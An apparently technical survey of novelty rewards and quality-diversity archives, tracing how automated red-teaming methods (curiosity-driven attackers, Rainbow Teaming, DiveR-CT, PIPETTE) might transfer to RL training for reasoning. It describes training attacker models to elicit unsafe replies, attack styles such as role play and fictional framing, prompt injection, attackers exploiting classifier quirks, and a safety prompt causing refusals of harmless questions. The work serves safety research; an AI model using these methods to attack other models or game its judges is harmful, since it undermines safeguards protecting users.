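# Novelty Rewards and Quality-Diversity Archives: From Red Teaming to Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning and Agents

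## Training by reward, loss of variety, and the question of transfer

Novelty rewards and quality-diversity archives are two families of methods for making a search return many different good results rather than repeats of one. People who test language models for harmful behaviour use both. In automated red teaming, one language model (the attacker) writes test prompts for another (the target) and is rewarded for prompts that make the target misbehave. An attacker trained this way tends to find one trick and repeat it, which makes for a poor test, and novelty rewards and archives are meant to prevent that. Training by reward is also a common way to make models better at mathematics, programming and multi-step computer tasks, and there too the model often narrows to a few approaches early. Whether novelty rewards and archives also work for these tasks is an open question.

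### How a language model learns from reward

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and a random draw picks one. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a chain of decisions in which the state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the reward usually comes only at the end. The policy is the model, seen as a probability distribution over outputs given a prompt, and a rollout is one complete output sampled from it. Adding a given token to a given text always produces the same new text, so any variety among rollouts comes from the policy.

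A small example is the problem of adding the odd numbers from 1 to 19. The answer is 100, and there are several ways to reach it. One can pair the ends (1 + 19, 3 + 17 and so on, giving five pairs of 20), remember that the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*², with *n* = 10, or add the numbers one by one. A natural mistake is to count nine odd numbers instead of ten and answer 81.

Training begins by sampling a group of rollouts for the problem, say eight. A short program returns 1 if a rollout's final answer is 100 and 0 if it isn't. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), which used a verification function in place of the learned reward model used in training from human feedback. Suppose only two of the eight rollouts are right, one by pairing and one by squaring.

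The next step is to turn these rewards into instructions for changing the model. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the algorithm that much of this literature uses, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It scores each rollout against the others in its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$ and $A_i$ is its advantage. With two rewards of 1 and six of 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets about −0.58. Every token gets its rollout's advantage, so the update makes the tokens of the two correct rollouts more probable in their contexts and the tokens of the six wrong ones less probable.

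Two mechanisms limit how much training changes the policy. Clipping removes the incentive to move a token's probability more than a set fraction, often 20%, from its value when the rollouts were sampled. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty grows as the policy drifts from a reference model, usually the base model (the model before reinforcement learning). The updated policy then generates new rollouts, and the cycle repeats.

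The pairing solution and the squaring solution both got an advantage of +1.73. The reward gives no extra credit for knowing two methods, and if six later rollouts solve the problem by pairing and one by squaring, training reinforces pairing six times and squaring once. When all eight rollouts are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

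### Entropy and pass@k

Researchers track the loss of variety mostly with two numbers. The first is policy entropy, a measure of how spread out the policy's probabilities are. For a single step with text-so-far $s$ it is

$$H(s) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\log \pi(a \mid s)$$

where the sum runs over possible next tokens $a$ and $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability of each. If two tokens are equally likely and nothing else is possible, the entropy (with natural logarithms) is 0.69. At 90 to 10 it is 0.33, and at 99 to 1 it is 0.06. The figure in training logs is usually an average over all the tokens of many rollouts.

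In *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model with GRPO. Its average entropy began at about 0.25, dropped sharply within the first 50 steps and then fell to nearly zero. A fast early fall like this is called entropy collapse. According to Xu and colleagues, it happens because the token-level updates that lower entropy outweigh those that raise it. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of training runs, reports a slower decline in a search agent, from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. It attributes the decline to a feedback loop in which rewarding successful outputs concentrates probability on them, which reduces exploration and makes the same outputs more likely to be rewarded again.

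Collapse also weakens training. As the rollouts for a problem become more alike, their relative scores separate good from bad less well and progress stalls, according to *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025). Too much entropy can also hurt training. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) describes entropy explosion, in which the policy becomes so random that noise swamps the learning signal.

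A deeper limitation of entropy is that it can be high even when a model has only one strategy. By strategy we mean a way of solving the problem, regardless of wording. A model that always pairs the ends, but words the solution in fifty ways, can have fairly high entropy. Yang and colleagues similarly criticize most exploration methods for language models because they act on tokens, and many different texts can follow one line of reasoning.

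The second number, pass@k, looks at results. It is the chance that at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. The obvious way to estimate it is to draw *k* answers and look, but this is noisy. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, instead drew a larger number *n* of answers per problem (200 in their case), counted the correct ones, *c*, and computed

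$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

averaged over problems. The fraction is the probability that *k* answers picked from the *n* without replacement are all wrong. For the group above, *n* = 8 and *c* = 2. With *k* = 1 the formula gives 0.25. With *k* = 4 there are 15 ways to pick four wrong answers and 70 ways to pick any four, so pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or about 0.79. A tempting shortcut plugs the observed success rate into 1 − (1 − 0.25)⁴ and gets 0.68, and Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased. The estimator has a condition of its own, which *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) spells out: the *n* answers must be independent draws from the model.

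Codex, the programming model that Chen and colleagues built, solved 28.8% of their test problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. They also found that the best sampling temperature, a setting that flattens or sharpens the token probabilities, rises with *k*, the number of samples per problem. More varied samples help when only one of them has to be correct. For one of their smaller models, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100.

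A hypothetical example shows why people who worry about narrowing care about large *k*. Model A solves each of ten problems 30% of the time. Model B always solves six of them and never solves the other four. B scores twice as high on pass@1 (0.6 against 0.3), but on pass@16 A scores above 0.99 while B stays at 0.6. If training turned A into B, the model became reliable on six problems but lost the ability to solve the other four. Pass@k is still a crude measure of variety, because it counts a problem the model can solve by three methods the same as one it can solve by a single method.

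### An attacker trains the same way

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) established the basic method of automated red teaming. An attacker model writes a prompt, the target model replies, and a classifier judges whether the reply is harmful. In the reinforcement-learning version, the attacker is the policy, its prompt is the action, and the classifier's score of the reply is the reward. *DiveR-CT* (2024) also treats red teaming as a Markov decision process, as Yang and colleagues do for text generation in general.

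| | Solving a maths problem | Attacking a target |
|---|---|---|
| The policy reads | The problem | An instruction to test some behaviour |
| The policy writes | A worked solution | A prompt |
| Before the reward | Nothing further happens | The target replies to the prompt |
| The reward | A program's check of the final answer | A classifier's score of the reply |

RLVR and standard red teaming have objectives of almost the same form. *DéjàQ* (2026) writes the RLVR objective as the expected reward minus a weighted KL penalty. *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models* (Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) writes the red-teaming objective the same way, with the expected harmfulness of the reply in place of the expected reward. However, a tester wants to find every prompt that works, because each one the attacker misses is a vulnerability that stays unfixed, while someone with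 a maths problem usually needs only one correct answer.

The narrowing showed up in the first experiments. Perez and colleagues used a 280-billion-parameter chatbot as the target and had an untrained attacker generate half a million questions, of which 3.7% drew offensive replies. With the weakest KL penalty they tried, reinforcement learning raised the rate above 40%, but 78% of the trained attacker's test cases shared a single word. With the strongest penalty, the questions were about as hard and as varied as those written by paid human testers. The penalty therefore helps, but it works by keeping the attacker close to where it started. When Hong and colleagues raised the penalty, they got more variety but fewer successful attacks.

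*Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023) tested the effect of removing the extra reward its attacker normally earned for variety within a batch. Without this reward, the attacker collapsed onto a very narrow set of prompts, whether the goal was to elicit toxic replies or untrue ones.

These older attackers were trained with algorithms other than GRPO, which leaves some doubt that the two kinds of narrowing are alike. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) partly reduces that doubt. Tava trained a 14-billion-parameter attacker with GRPO and a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the same recipe as in the problem of the odd numbers, while a smaller defending model trained against it. He measured variety by converting the attacks into numerical vectors that place similar texts close together, then averaging the distances between attacks written for the same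 purpose. After 24 updates, the attackers in three runs kept 61% to 63% of the untrained attacker's variety, while their success rate on the first attempt rose from 0–4% to 58–85%. Requests framed as fiction or hypotheticals made up none of the 20 successful attacks before training and 63% of those near the end.

Variety did not fall steadily in every run. In two runs it first rose, in one case to 1.66 times its starting value. Tava tested on only 26 harmful behaviours and decided when to stop after looking at intermediate results. The attacks also grew longer during training, and a comparison at similar lengths puts the remaining spread at about 70% instead of 62%. The experiment had no comparison arm that rewarded variety. Still, an algorithm from mathematics training, with a right-or-wrong reward, made an attacker both better and narrower, as one would expect if the two problems have a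 common cause.

### Four different requests for variety

Methods for encouraging diversity in this literature set at least four different goals for a policy, and a policy can meet any one of them while failing the others.

An entropy bonus encourages randomness by adding reward for outputs to which the policy gave low probability. A policy that spreads its probability over more outputs gets more reward, even if those outputs are eight differently worded solutions that all pair the ends of the odd numbers. Hong and colleagues point out that a policy can remain random and still keep returning to a few prompts it has used before. In their tests, the entropy bonus alone slightly raised a measure of diversity based on meaning but did not change one based on shared word sequences.

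A novelty bonus rewards an output for differing from earlier ones, so it requires a memory of those outputs and a measure of similarity. Hong and colleagues, whose curiosity reward is the best-known case in red teaming, compare each new prompt with all the prompts the attacker has written during training. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also rewards an attacker for differing from its past attempts. The bonus for an output shrinks with repetition. After a few hundred solutions by pairing, a solution by squaring receives a larger bonus, and after a few hundred by squaring, a different method does.

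Nothing in this scheme ensures that the final policy still uses pairing. This matters little to a red team, which can save every prompt as it is generated, and Hong and colleagues scored their method on all the test cases generated during training. But a developer who wants a model that is better at mathematics keeps the final model and discards the rollouts. Good results on variety over the course of training therefore do not establish that the finished model produces varied output.

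A diversity reward within the batch, as in *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, compares outputs only with others sampled at the same time, so it needs no memory. Four rollouts that use pairing and four that use squaring would satisfy it at this step and every later one. This is closer to what the developer wants, because it rewards variety in the current policy. But it gives no incentive to look for a third method once two keep the batch varied enough.

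Unlike a novelty reward, an archive stores solutions outside the policy, in a grid to be filled with good ones. Someone first chooses a descriptor, the features that decide which cell a solution belongs to. In the odd-number example, these might be the solution's method and length. MAP-Elites, the standard algorithm, keeps the best solution found so far in each cell. A clumsy solution by squaring is kept even if pairing gives better ones, because the two methods belong to different cells. The archive keeps its variety however the policy changes, and the model that writes the candidates needs no further training. For red teaming, the filled grid can be the finished product, but for reasoning, the stored solutions must get back into the model through further training, which could itself reduce variety.

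Some methods change the goal of training instead of adding bonuses. *Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) uses distribution matching, training an attacker to produce prompts in proportion to their reward, so that two equally successful prompts should come up equally often. Under ordinary reward maximization, a policy that always produced one of the two would score just as well as one that produced both.

### The question in two parts

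Whether the red-teaming methods carry over to reasoning and agents is two questions. The first is whether they keep variety that the base model already has. A base model may solve the odd-number problem by pairing, by squaring and by plain addition, and ordinary training may leave it with pairing alone. A bonus works in this sense if it keeps all three strategies while accuracy rises. The natural test is to compare the trained model with its base model on pass@k at large *k*, and ideally on the number of distinct strategies too.

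The other question is whether the methods find solutions that the base model would not have found. This is a much stronger claim, and higher scores than ordinary training cannot prove it, since a bonus that only slows the loss of variety would also produce them. The answer also depends on how many samples are drawn from the base model. If the base model solves a problem 1% of the time, eight samples will contain no correct answer about 92% of the time, and the problem will seem beyond the model's ability. With 256 samples, the chance of getting no correct answer is under 8%.

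The same arithmetic shows where a novelty bonus could make a difference. Under plain GRPO, 92% of the groups of eight for such a problem would contain only wrong answers and provide no learning signal. With a bonus, the eight wrong rollouts no longer receive equal rewards, so the most unusual one gets a positive advantage and the policy moves towards it. That rollout could be the first half of a new method or just as well an unusual way of getting the sum wrong, and the bonus rewards both equally.

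## What novelty rewards and archives achieved in red teaming

The best-known novelty reward and the best-known archive in red teaming both date from 2024. Hong and colleagues trained an attacker with a curiosity term that gives extra reward for prompts unlike earlier ones. In *Rainbow Teaming*, Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024) filled an archive using an attacker they did not train. The target models are now several generations old, so the success rates are a poor guide to current models. The experiments still show how a diversity term changes a search and where it goes wrong.

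### The curiosity objective, term by term

The attacker $\pi$ reads an instruction $z$ and writes a prompt $x$, and the target replies with $y$. Hong and colleagues train the attacker to maximize the average of

$$R(y) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \lambda_E \log \pi(x \mid z) + \lambda_B B_{\text{SelfBLEU}}(x) + \lambda_C B_{\text{Cos}}(x)$$

The first two terms are the ordinary red-teaming objective. The attack reward $R(y)$ is the classifier's probability that the reply is toxic. The KL penalty is measured from the pretrained model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and has a weight $\beta$ of only 0.001.

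The third term is the entropy bonus. It adds 6.9 times $\lambda_E$ to the reward for a prompt with a probability of one in a thousand, and 2.3 times $\lambda_E$ for one with a probability of one in ten.

The last two terms are the novelty rewards, and both compare the new prompt with a stored list of everything the attacker has written so far in training. SelfBLEU compares wording by measuring how many of a prompt's short word sequences already occur in the earlier prompts, and the reward is the negative of that overlap. If the attacker has written "list three rivers in France" and now writes "name three rivers in France", three of the four word pairs in the new prompt are repeats, so the reward is low. "Which French waterways reach the Atlantic?" shares no word pair with the old prompt, so it counts as entirely new, although the topic is nearly the same.

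The embedding reward is there to catch this second case. It compares prompts as vectors, which an embedding model produces so that similar meanings point in similar directions. If $\theta_i$ is the angle between the new prompt's vector and that of the $i$-th of $n$ earlier prompts, the reward is

$$B_{\text{Cos}}(x) = -(\cos\theta_1 + \cos\theta_2 + \dots + \cos\theta_n)$$

As written, this sum would grow with the list and soon outweigh the attack reward. The appendix gives a range of 0 to 1 for both novelty terms, so the code presumably takes an average instead. Both terms have a weight of 1.0, which puts them on the same scale as the attack reward. The entropy bonus has a weight of 0.01, and raising it to 1.0 considerably reduced the share of toxic replies.

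The entropy bonus favours unlikely prompts, but it cannot replace the list of past prompts because it depends only on the current policy, while coverage depends on the whole history. Suppose one attacker uses four working prompts, each a quarter of the time. Its entropy over whole prompts stays at ln 4, or about 1.39, and after a thousand rounds the tester still has four prompts. A second attacker also spreads its probability evenly over four prompts but moves to four new ones every round. Its entropy is the same at every moment, but after a thousand rounds the tester has four thousand prompts. Both attackers therefore receive the same entropy bonus, whatever its weight. Novelty rewards are higher for the second attacker, because the first attacker's bonus shrinks with each repetition.

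### Results against small targets

Hong and colleagues used PPO, an older algorithm than GRPO, to train the attacker, a GPT-2 model with 137 million parameters, which is small by current standards. In the first task, the attacker received the first four words of a film review and added up to ten tokens, and the target, another GPT-2, continued the text. In the second task, the attacker received three sample instructions and generated a fourth for an instruction-following target, either a GPT-2 variant or the seven-billion-parameter Dolly.

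The main baselines were plain RL, which uses only the first two terms of the objective, and RL+TDiv, which adds the batch-diversity reward from *Explore, Establish, Exploit*. In Hong and colleagues' implementation, this reward is higher when the target's replies are more varied.

On film reviews, the curiosity-trained attacker drew toxic replies about as often as the baselines, and its prompts were clearly more varied in wording and meaning. On the instruction tasks, it also succeeded more often than the baselines, at every toxicity threshold and against both targets. Hong and colleagues suspect that exploration helps there because effective prompts are harder to find. The instruction-task result is more relevant to mathematics and agents, where success is the aim and variety is usually a means to it.

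The gap was widest against two further targets, Vicuna-7B and GPT-3.5. With 120,000 prompts each, the curiosity-trained attacker found around 50,000 distinct prompts whose replies scored above 0.9 for toxicity, and the baselines found around 500. RL+TDiv drew a higher proportion of toxic replies, but many of its prompts were identical. Plain RL's results varied widely with the random seed, and four otherwise identical runs against GPT-3.5 found 11, 39, 69 and 8,395 distinct prompts.

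The most quoted result is also the weakest. Against LLaMA2-7b-chat, which Meta had trained to avoid toxic output, the attacker found 196 prompts whose replies the classifier called toxic. But in one of the printed examples, the prompt asks whether a cat is a good friend, the model politely replies that cats can't be friends with humans, and the classifier gives this reply a toxicity of 98.7%. Most of the other printed examples are confused refusals of the same kind. The attacker seems to have found 196 prompts that fool the classifier rather than prompts that elicit toxic replies. The same problem undermines a comparison in which 16 people wrote 100 prompts and none of the prompts scored above 0.5. Those people were presumably looking for replies that really were toxic.

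Hong and colleagues checked the classifier by having GPT-4 label 3,000 of Dolly's replies for each method. GPT-4 agreed with the classifier on about 76% of all the replies, but on only 53% of those the classifier called toxic (23.6 out of every 44.5). The paper reports a precision of 0.71, though that figure matches the harmless replies in its own table of agreements. The comparison between methods may still hold, because they all faced the same classifier. But a novelty reward could make the classifier's errors a bigger problem, because prompts that exploit them can be both new and rewarded.

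The film-review task best isolates the effect of the novelty terms, because Hong and colleagues switched the reward terms on and off while keeping the attacker, the target and the algorithm fixed. The SelfBLEU reward increased variety in both wording and meaning. The embedding reward also helped, and combining both rewards with the entropy bonus gave the most variety, with about the same success. Raising the sampling temperature from 0.7 to 2.0 during training also increased variety, but much less than the novelty rewards did. So the novelty terms do cause the extra variety, at least for a GPT-2 target. However, the evaluation measured variety by word overlap and embedding distance, which the attacker had been trained to improve.

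### When novelty crowds out success

The easiest way to be novel is to write nonsense, because a random string of letters shares no words with anything else. For the instruction tasks, Hong and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty equal to a detector's estimate of the probability that the prompt was gibberish, and they report that every method easily learned to avoid it. Even so, the attacker sometimes wrote unfinished sentences to exploit Dolly's tendency to continue text instead of following it as an instruction.

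The method therefore has to balance several weights, which Hong and colleagues name as its main limitation. The novelty weight needs tuning to stop novelty from dominating the objective, and the right value can depend on the model and the task.

A later method, *DiveR-CT*, sets a limit on gibberish in place of a fixed penalty. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RedRFT*, write this approach as

$$\max_\pi \; J_{\text{tox}} + \lambda J_{\text{nov}} \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{\text{gib}} \le \tau$$

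where the three $J$ terms are the attacker's average toxicity reward, novelty reward and gibberish score, and $\tau$ is the most gibberish the tester will accept. During training, the penalty on gibberish rises whenever the attacker exceeds the limit and falls when it is within it. Nobody has to guess the right penalty in advance, although the novelty weight $\lambda$ remains.

Zheng and colleagues built a benchmark that runs five attackers, including plain RL, the curiosity method and *DiveR-CT*, on the same PPO code, so that only the novelty reward and the constraint differ. The constrained methods balanced toxicity and prompt readability better than plain RL and the curiosity method did. It is unclear how much of this advantage comes from the constraint, because *DiveR-CT* also changes the novelty reward to compare each prompt with its nearest neighbours among earlier prompts. None of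 the five attackers scored above 0.5 on a measure that combines toxicity with diversity.

The benchmark also corrects two faults in earlier evaluations. Researchers had counted gibberish prompts as successes, and they had used the novelty scores recorded during training, when early prompts look novel partly because there is little to compare them with. Zheng and colleagues drop the gibberish and recompute every prompt's diversity against the full list at the end. An attacker trained with their new diversity score as a reward beat *DiveR-CT* by a large margin on the combined measure, but that measure includes the same score, which makes the result less impressive. GPT-2 was both attacker and target throughout, so whether the ranking holds for larger models is unknown.

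*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) found the trade-off harder to control in a larger experiment with Qwen3-8B as the attacker. Reinforcement learning consistently made the attacker more effective, but its successful attacks were slightly less varied than those of the untrained model. Adding a diversity reward sometimes produced an attacker that was both more successful on unfamiliar goals and more varied. It also made training less stable, and some runs collapsed and produced very poor attackers. Among the trained attackers, however, the more successful ones also tended to be more varied, which suggests that success and variety don't always compete.

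### How MAP-Elites fills an archive

An archive avoids weighing novelty against success, because a new solution competes only with the current occupant of its own cell. MAP-Elites begins with a few random solutions in a grid. It then repeats a short cycle:

1. Pick a stored solution at random.
2. Change it to make a new one.
3. Measure the new solution's quality, called its fitness.
4. Use its descriptor to find the cell it belongs in.
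5. Store it if the cell is empty or if it beats the occupant.

This harmless example uses trivia questions. A question's fitness is the share of ten attempts in which a small model answers it wrongly. The grid combines three question words with three topics, and three of its nine cells are full at the start. The arrows show what two insertions change.

| | Food | Rivers | Music |
|---|---|---|---|
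| Who | empty | empty | 0.6 |
| When | 0.3 → 0.8 | empty | empty |
| Where | empty → 0.2 | 0.7 | empty |

The search picks "When did tomatoes reach Europe?", which has a fitness of 0.3, and changes it to "Where did tomatoes first grow?" The small model gets the new question wrong in two of ten attempts, so its fitness is 0.2. That is the lowest in the grid, but the cell for "where" questions about food is empty, so the search adds the question there.

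Next, the search happens to pick this new question and changes it to "When did Italian cooks begin to use tomatoes?" The model gets that wrong eight times out of ten, a score of 0.8, so it replaces the original question, which scored 0.3, in the category of "when" questions about food. A search that kept only its best question would have discarded the one that scored 0.2 and could not have used it to reach the one that scored 0.8. Researchers in this area call such intermediate solutions stepping stones.

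An archive's coverage is the share of its cells that are filled, which here rises from three ninths to four ninths. Its QD-score is the sum of all the fitness values, which here rises from 1.6 to 2.3. The grid can discard good questions. For example, it would discard a new question about rivers with a fitness of 0.65 because that cell already holds one with a fitness of 0.7, even though the new question is better than two of the four in the archive.

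### The Rainbow Teaming loop

Samvelyan and colleagues adapted this cycle to attack prompts. Their grid had 100 cells, one for each combination of ten risk categories, such as fraud or self-harm, and ten attack styles, such as role play or deliberate misspelling. They changed the standard cycle by choosing the destination cell first and by replacing the fitness score with a comparison.

1. The search picks a parent prompt uniformly at random from the archive.
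2. It picks a destination cell, favouring cells whose current prompts score low.
3. A language model, Llama 2 70B, rewrites the parent twice, first to suit the destination's risk category and then to suit its style.
4. A filter discards the new prompt if its wording is too close to the parent's. This removed about 24% of candidates.
5. The target replies, and a judge (Llama 2 70B again) decides whether this reply is more harmful than the reply to the cell's current prompt. The judge makes several comparisons, with the order of the two replies swapped, and the majority wins.
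6. The winning prompt takes the cell.

The preference in step 2 is strong. At the setting Samvelyan and colleagues used, a cell with a score of 0.2 should be about 1,100 times as likely to come up as one with 0.9. (This assumes a minus sign that the printed formula lacks. As printed, the formula would favour the cells that already score high, against its own comment.)

Choosing the cell first removes the need for a classifier to sort new prompts and pushes the rewriting model into categories it might otherwise neglect. However, nothing checks whether the rewritten prompt has the intended style, so a prompt in the "role play" cell may not use role play, even though the model was instructed to use it.

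### What the archives contained

After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the prompts in the archives drew unsafe replies from Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, according to GPT-4. The figure was 98% for Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. These percentages cover only the 100 prompts that survived a much larger search, so they are not the odds that any one attempt succeeds. A system prompt that stressed safety cut the rate for Llama 2-chat 7B to 51%, but it also made the model refuse some harmless questions.

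The two simplest alternatives had lower success rates against Llama 2-chat 7B. In one, Samvelyan and colleagues ignored the archive and wrote every prompt from scratch. In the other, they rewrote each prompt only within its own cell. An archive is therefore useful partly because it supplies starting points for other categories. This could matter for any hard search, even when nobody needs a varied collection at the end.

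A full grid can still contain many similar prompts. When Samvelyan and colleagues switched off the similarity filter, the success rate rose from 92% to 99%, but the overlap in wording between prompts in the archive, again measured with SelfBLEU, nearly doubled, from 0.42 to 0.79. The categories aren't mutually exclusive, so one effective prompt could fill many cells with small changes. This experiment is the clearest ablation of a diversity mechanism in the archive work.

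The choice of judge mattered as much here as it did for the curiosity reward. In one ablation, the search kept whichever prompt got the higher unsafe score from Llama Guard, a safety classifier. The success rate then rose as measured by Llama Guard but fell as measured by GPT-4, which suggests that the search was exploiting the classifier's quirks. The archive also stopped changing once the scores reached their maximum, while the search with the comparison-based judge continued to find improvements.

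Even for the version with the comparing judge, measured success depended heavily on the evaluator. Samvelyan and colleagues generated 1,000 prompts for JailbreakBench, a set of 100 specific harmful requests. Llama Guard counted 66 successes, while the benchmark's own classifier counted 8. In a separate cybersecurity test, the automatic evaluation rated every prompt successful against all four targets, while human experts put the rate between 80% and 94%. Evaluators were closer on ordinary safety prompts, where humans agreed with each other on 83% of replies, with GPT-4 on 81% and with Llama Guard on 78%.

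Samvelyan and colleagues tested whether the archives were useful as fine-tuning data. They built 15 archives against Llama 2-chat 7B, with 1,500 prompts in total. They then paired the prompts from 12 archives with safe refusals and fine-tuned the model on the pairs. On prompts from the other three archives, the attack success rate fell from 92% to 0.3%. Scores on general tests of mathematics and knowledge fell by less than one percentage point.

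Then they ran the whole search again on the trained model, and the search reached a success rate of 39%. This is a more realistic test than the one that gave 0.3%, which used prompts much like those the model had trained on, because a real attacker can look for new prompts. The drop from 92% to 39% is still large. But they didn't compare the model with one trained on 1,200 repetitive attacks, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the variety of the prompts.

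### Trivia questions instead of attacks

Samvelyan and colleagues also used their method outside safety, to find trivia questions that a model gets wrong. The archive's three dimensions were topic, question word and question length. The target was Llama 2-chat 7B, and the larger Llama 2-chat 70B served as an oracle that would presumably give better answers. A question got a fitness of 1 if the judge found it factual and the oracle's answer better than the target's. A question that failed this test could still enter an empty cell with a fitness of 0.1, as a stepping stone. One successful question asked for the name of the ship in *Moby-Dick*. The target answered "USS Enterprise" and the oracle answered "Pequod".

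Compared with a search that wrote every question from scratch, reusing archived questions raised average fitness from 0.79 to 0.91 and coverage from 90% to 97%, and reduced the overlap in wording from 0.60 to 0.50. The search from scratch had particular trouble filling the cells for short questions.

This shows that the method can work on factual tasks as well as harmful ones, but it is limited evidence about reasoning. The method was still used to find weaknesses, since the archive collected questions that the target fails. Samvelyan and colleagues did not train the target on these questions to see if it improved. Storing varied correct solutions and teaching them to a model is a different task. No program checked the answers, so judging their correctness depended on two language models.

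### Variety in what?

People have to choose an archive's dimensions, which Samvelyan and colleagues list among their method's limitations. Their categories were fixed in advance, so an attack style that nobody had thought of had no cell in the grid. The size of the grid also capped the number of prompts a run could return. One successor, Ruby Teaming, added a memory of earlier attempts as a third dimension, but people still chose the other two.

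Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, accept a grid made by hand and bring it into the training of the attacker. Their objection to the curiosity reward is that two prompts can have distant embeddings and still use the same style of attack. Their grid has 14 risk categories and 11 styles. At each step the attacker gets an instruction to write a prompt for one cell, and its reward is the average over the target's replies of

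$$p(c \mid x, y)\; p(s \mid x)\; r(x, y)$$

Here $r$ is the toxicity of the reply, and the two probabilities are the judges' estimates that the attack matches the requested category $c$ and style $s$. Suppose the toxicity is 0.9 and the category probability is 0.8. If the style probability is 0.9, the reward is about 0.65. If the attacker reverts to its usual style and the style probability is 0.1, the reward drops to about 0.07, even though the reply is just as toxic.

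This reward trains the final attacker to produce attacks for any cell on request, including cells it mastered long ago, whereas a novelty reward pushes a policy away from whatever it did before. To support this, Wang and colleagues divide the styles among four attackers. They also store past attacks in a separate memory for each cell, so that a popular style can't push out the rest, and randomly alternate between learning from new attacks and from this memory.

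They report a QD-score about 26% higher and coverage about 28% higher than earlier methods, including an attacker trained by distribution matching. The evaluation used the same grid as the reward, with judges that estimate the same categories and styles, so the result shows that the attackers learned the grid well but is less informative about attacks outside it. The style labels are also somewhat uncertain because no specialized classifier for attack styles existed, so they came from a general-purpose language model instructed to name the style.

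Two papers from late 2026 try to do without a fixed grid. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) groups prompts into species by how compatible their texts are, and this compatibility determines which prompts can be combined to make new ones. The species can form during the search, but they are based on the prompts' text, so it is still unclear whether prompts in different species use different strategies or only different wording.

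*PIPETTE* (2026) studied that question for prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent will read. In the reinforcement-learning methods it examined, attackers could satisfy the diversity terms by rewording a few strategies, much as a model can reword a single solution. The attackers' estimated coverage of unseen attacks stopped growing during training.

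*PIPETTE* addresses this by rewarding the attacker for covering new strategies, measured against a dictionary of known ones. The dictionary has to change during training, because the attacker could otherwise learn to maximize the reward against a fixed list. The method also scales each kind of reward separately within a group of rollouts before adding them, much as GRPO scales a single reward. This keeps the all-or-nothing reward for success from overwhelming the coverage reward. If failed attacks can also earn the coverage reward, however, the scaling could amplify noise by turning tiny differences among them into full-sized advantages.

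## What theory predicts when the methods move to capability training

A novelty bonus that worked well in red teaming could have no lasting effect on a model trained for mathematics, because a red team keeps every prompt it finds, while a developer keeps only the final policy. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (Song, Kempe and Munos, 2025) separates two goals on this basis, either of which a policy can achieve without the other. Historical exploration means trying more things over the whole of training, and batch exploration means that the current policy's outputs differ from one another.

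Suppose the bonus for an answer is $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ counts how often that answer has come up. If the model has given one answer 100 times and another 25 times, the bonuses are 0.1 and 0.2, so the policy that collects the most bonus gives only the second answer. With eight rollouts per round, the two answers become equally common in the history after about ten rounds, even though each batch in those rounds contained only the second answer. Batch exploration can fail in the opposite way, because a model can produce varied batches by giving the same eight wrong answers every round without ever finding a new one.

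Song and colleagues point out that the usual goal in classical exploration theory is to find the best policy, which can be deterministic. A repetitive final policy is therefore acceptable under that theory.

The difference in product matters less if the goal is to find new solutions. Once a bonus has led the policy to a correct solution, the ordinary reward reinforces it, so the policy can keep using it after the bonus is gone. Keeping several strategies at once, however, requires something that preserves them until training ends.

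### The optimum keeps both strategies

A common argument for diversity bonuses is that maximizing reward makes a policy narrow. With a KL penalty, the best possible policy isn't narrower than the base model in its choice among correct answers. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, restate a well-known result about this policy:

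$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the base model, $R$ the reward, $\beta$ the weight of the KL penalty and $Z$ a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose a problem has two correct strategies, A and B. The base model uses A with probability 0.20 and B with probability 0.05, and gives a wrong answer with probability 0.75. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. With $\beta$ = 0.5, the formula multiplies the probability of each correct strategy by $e^2$, or about 7.39, which gives 1.48 for A and 0.37 for B. Wrong answers stay at 0.75. Dividing by the total of 2.60 gives the probabilities in the middle column below.

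| | Base model | Optimum, β = 0.5 | Optimum, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy A | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| Strategy B | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Wrong answers | 0.75 | 0.29 | under 0.001 |

A is four times as likely as B in every column, and B's own probability rises. Pass@k on this problem is therefore higher at the optimum than in the base model for every $k$. If training lowers pass@k or eliminates B, something other than this optimum must be the cause.

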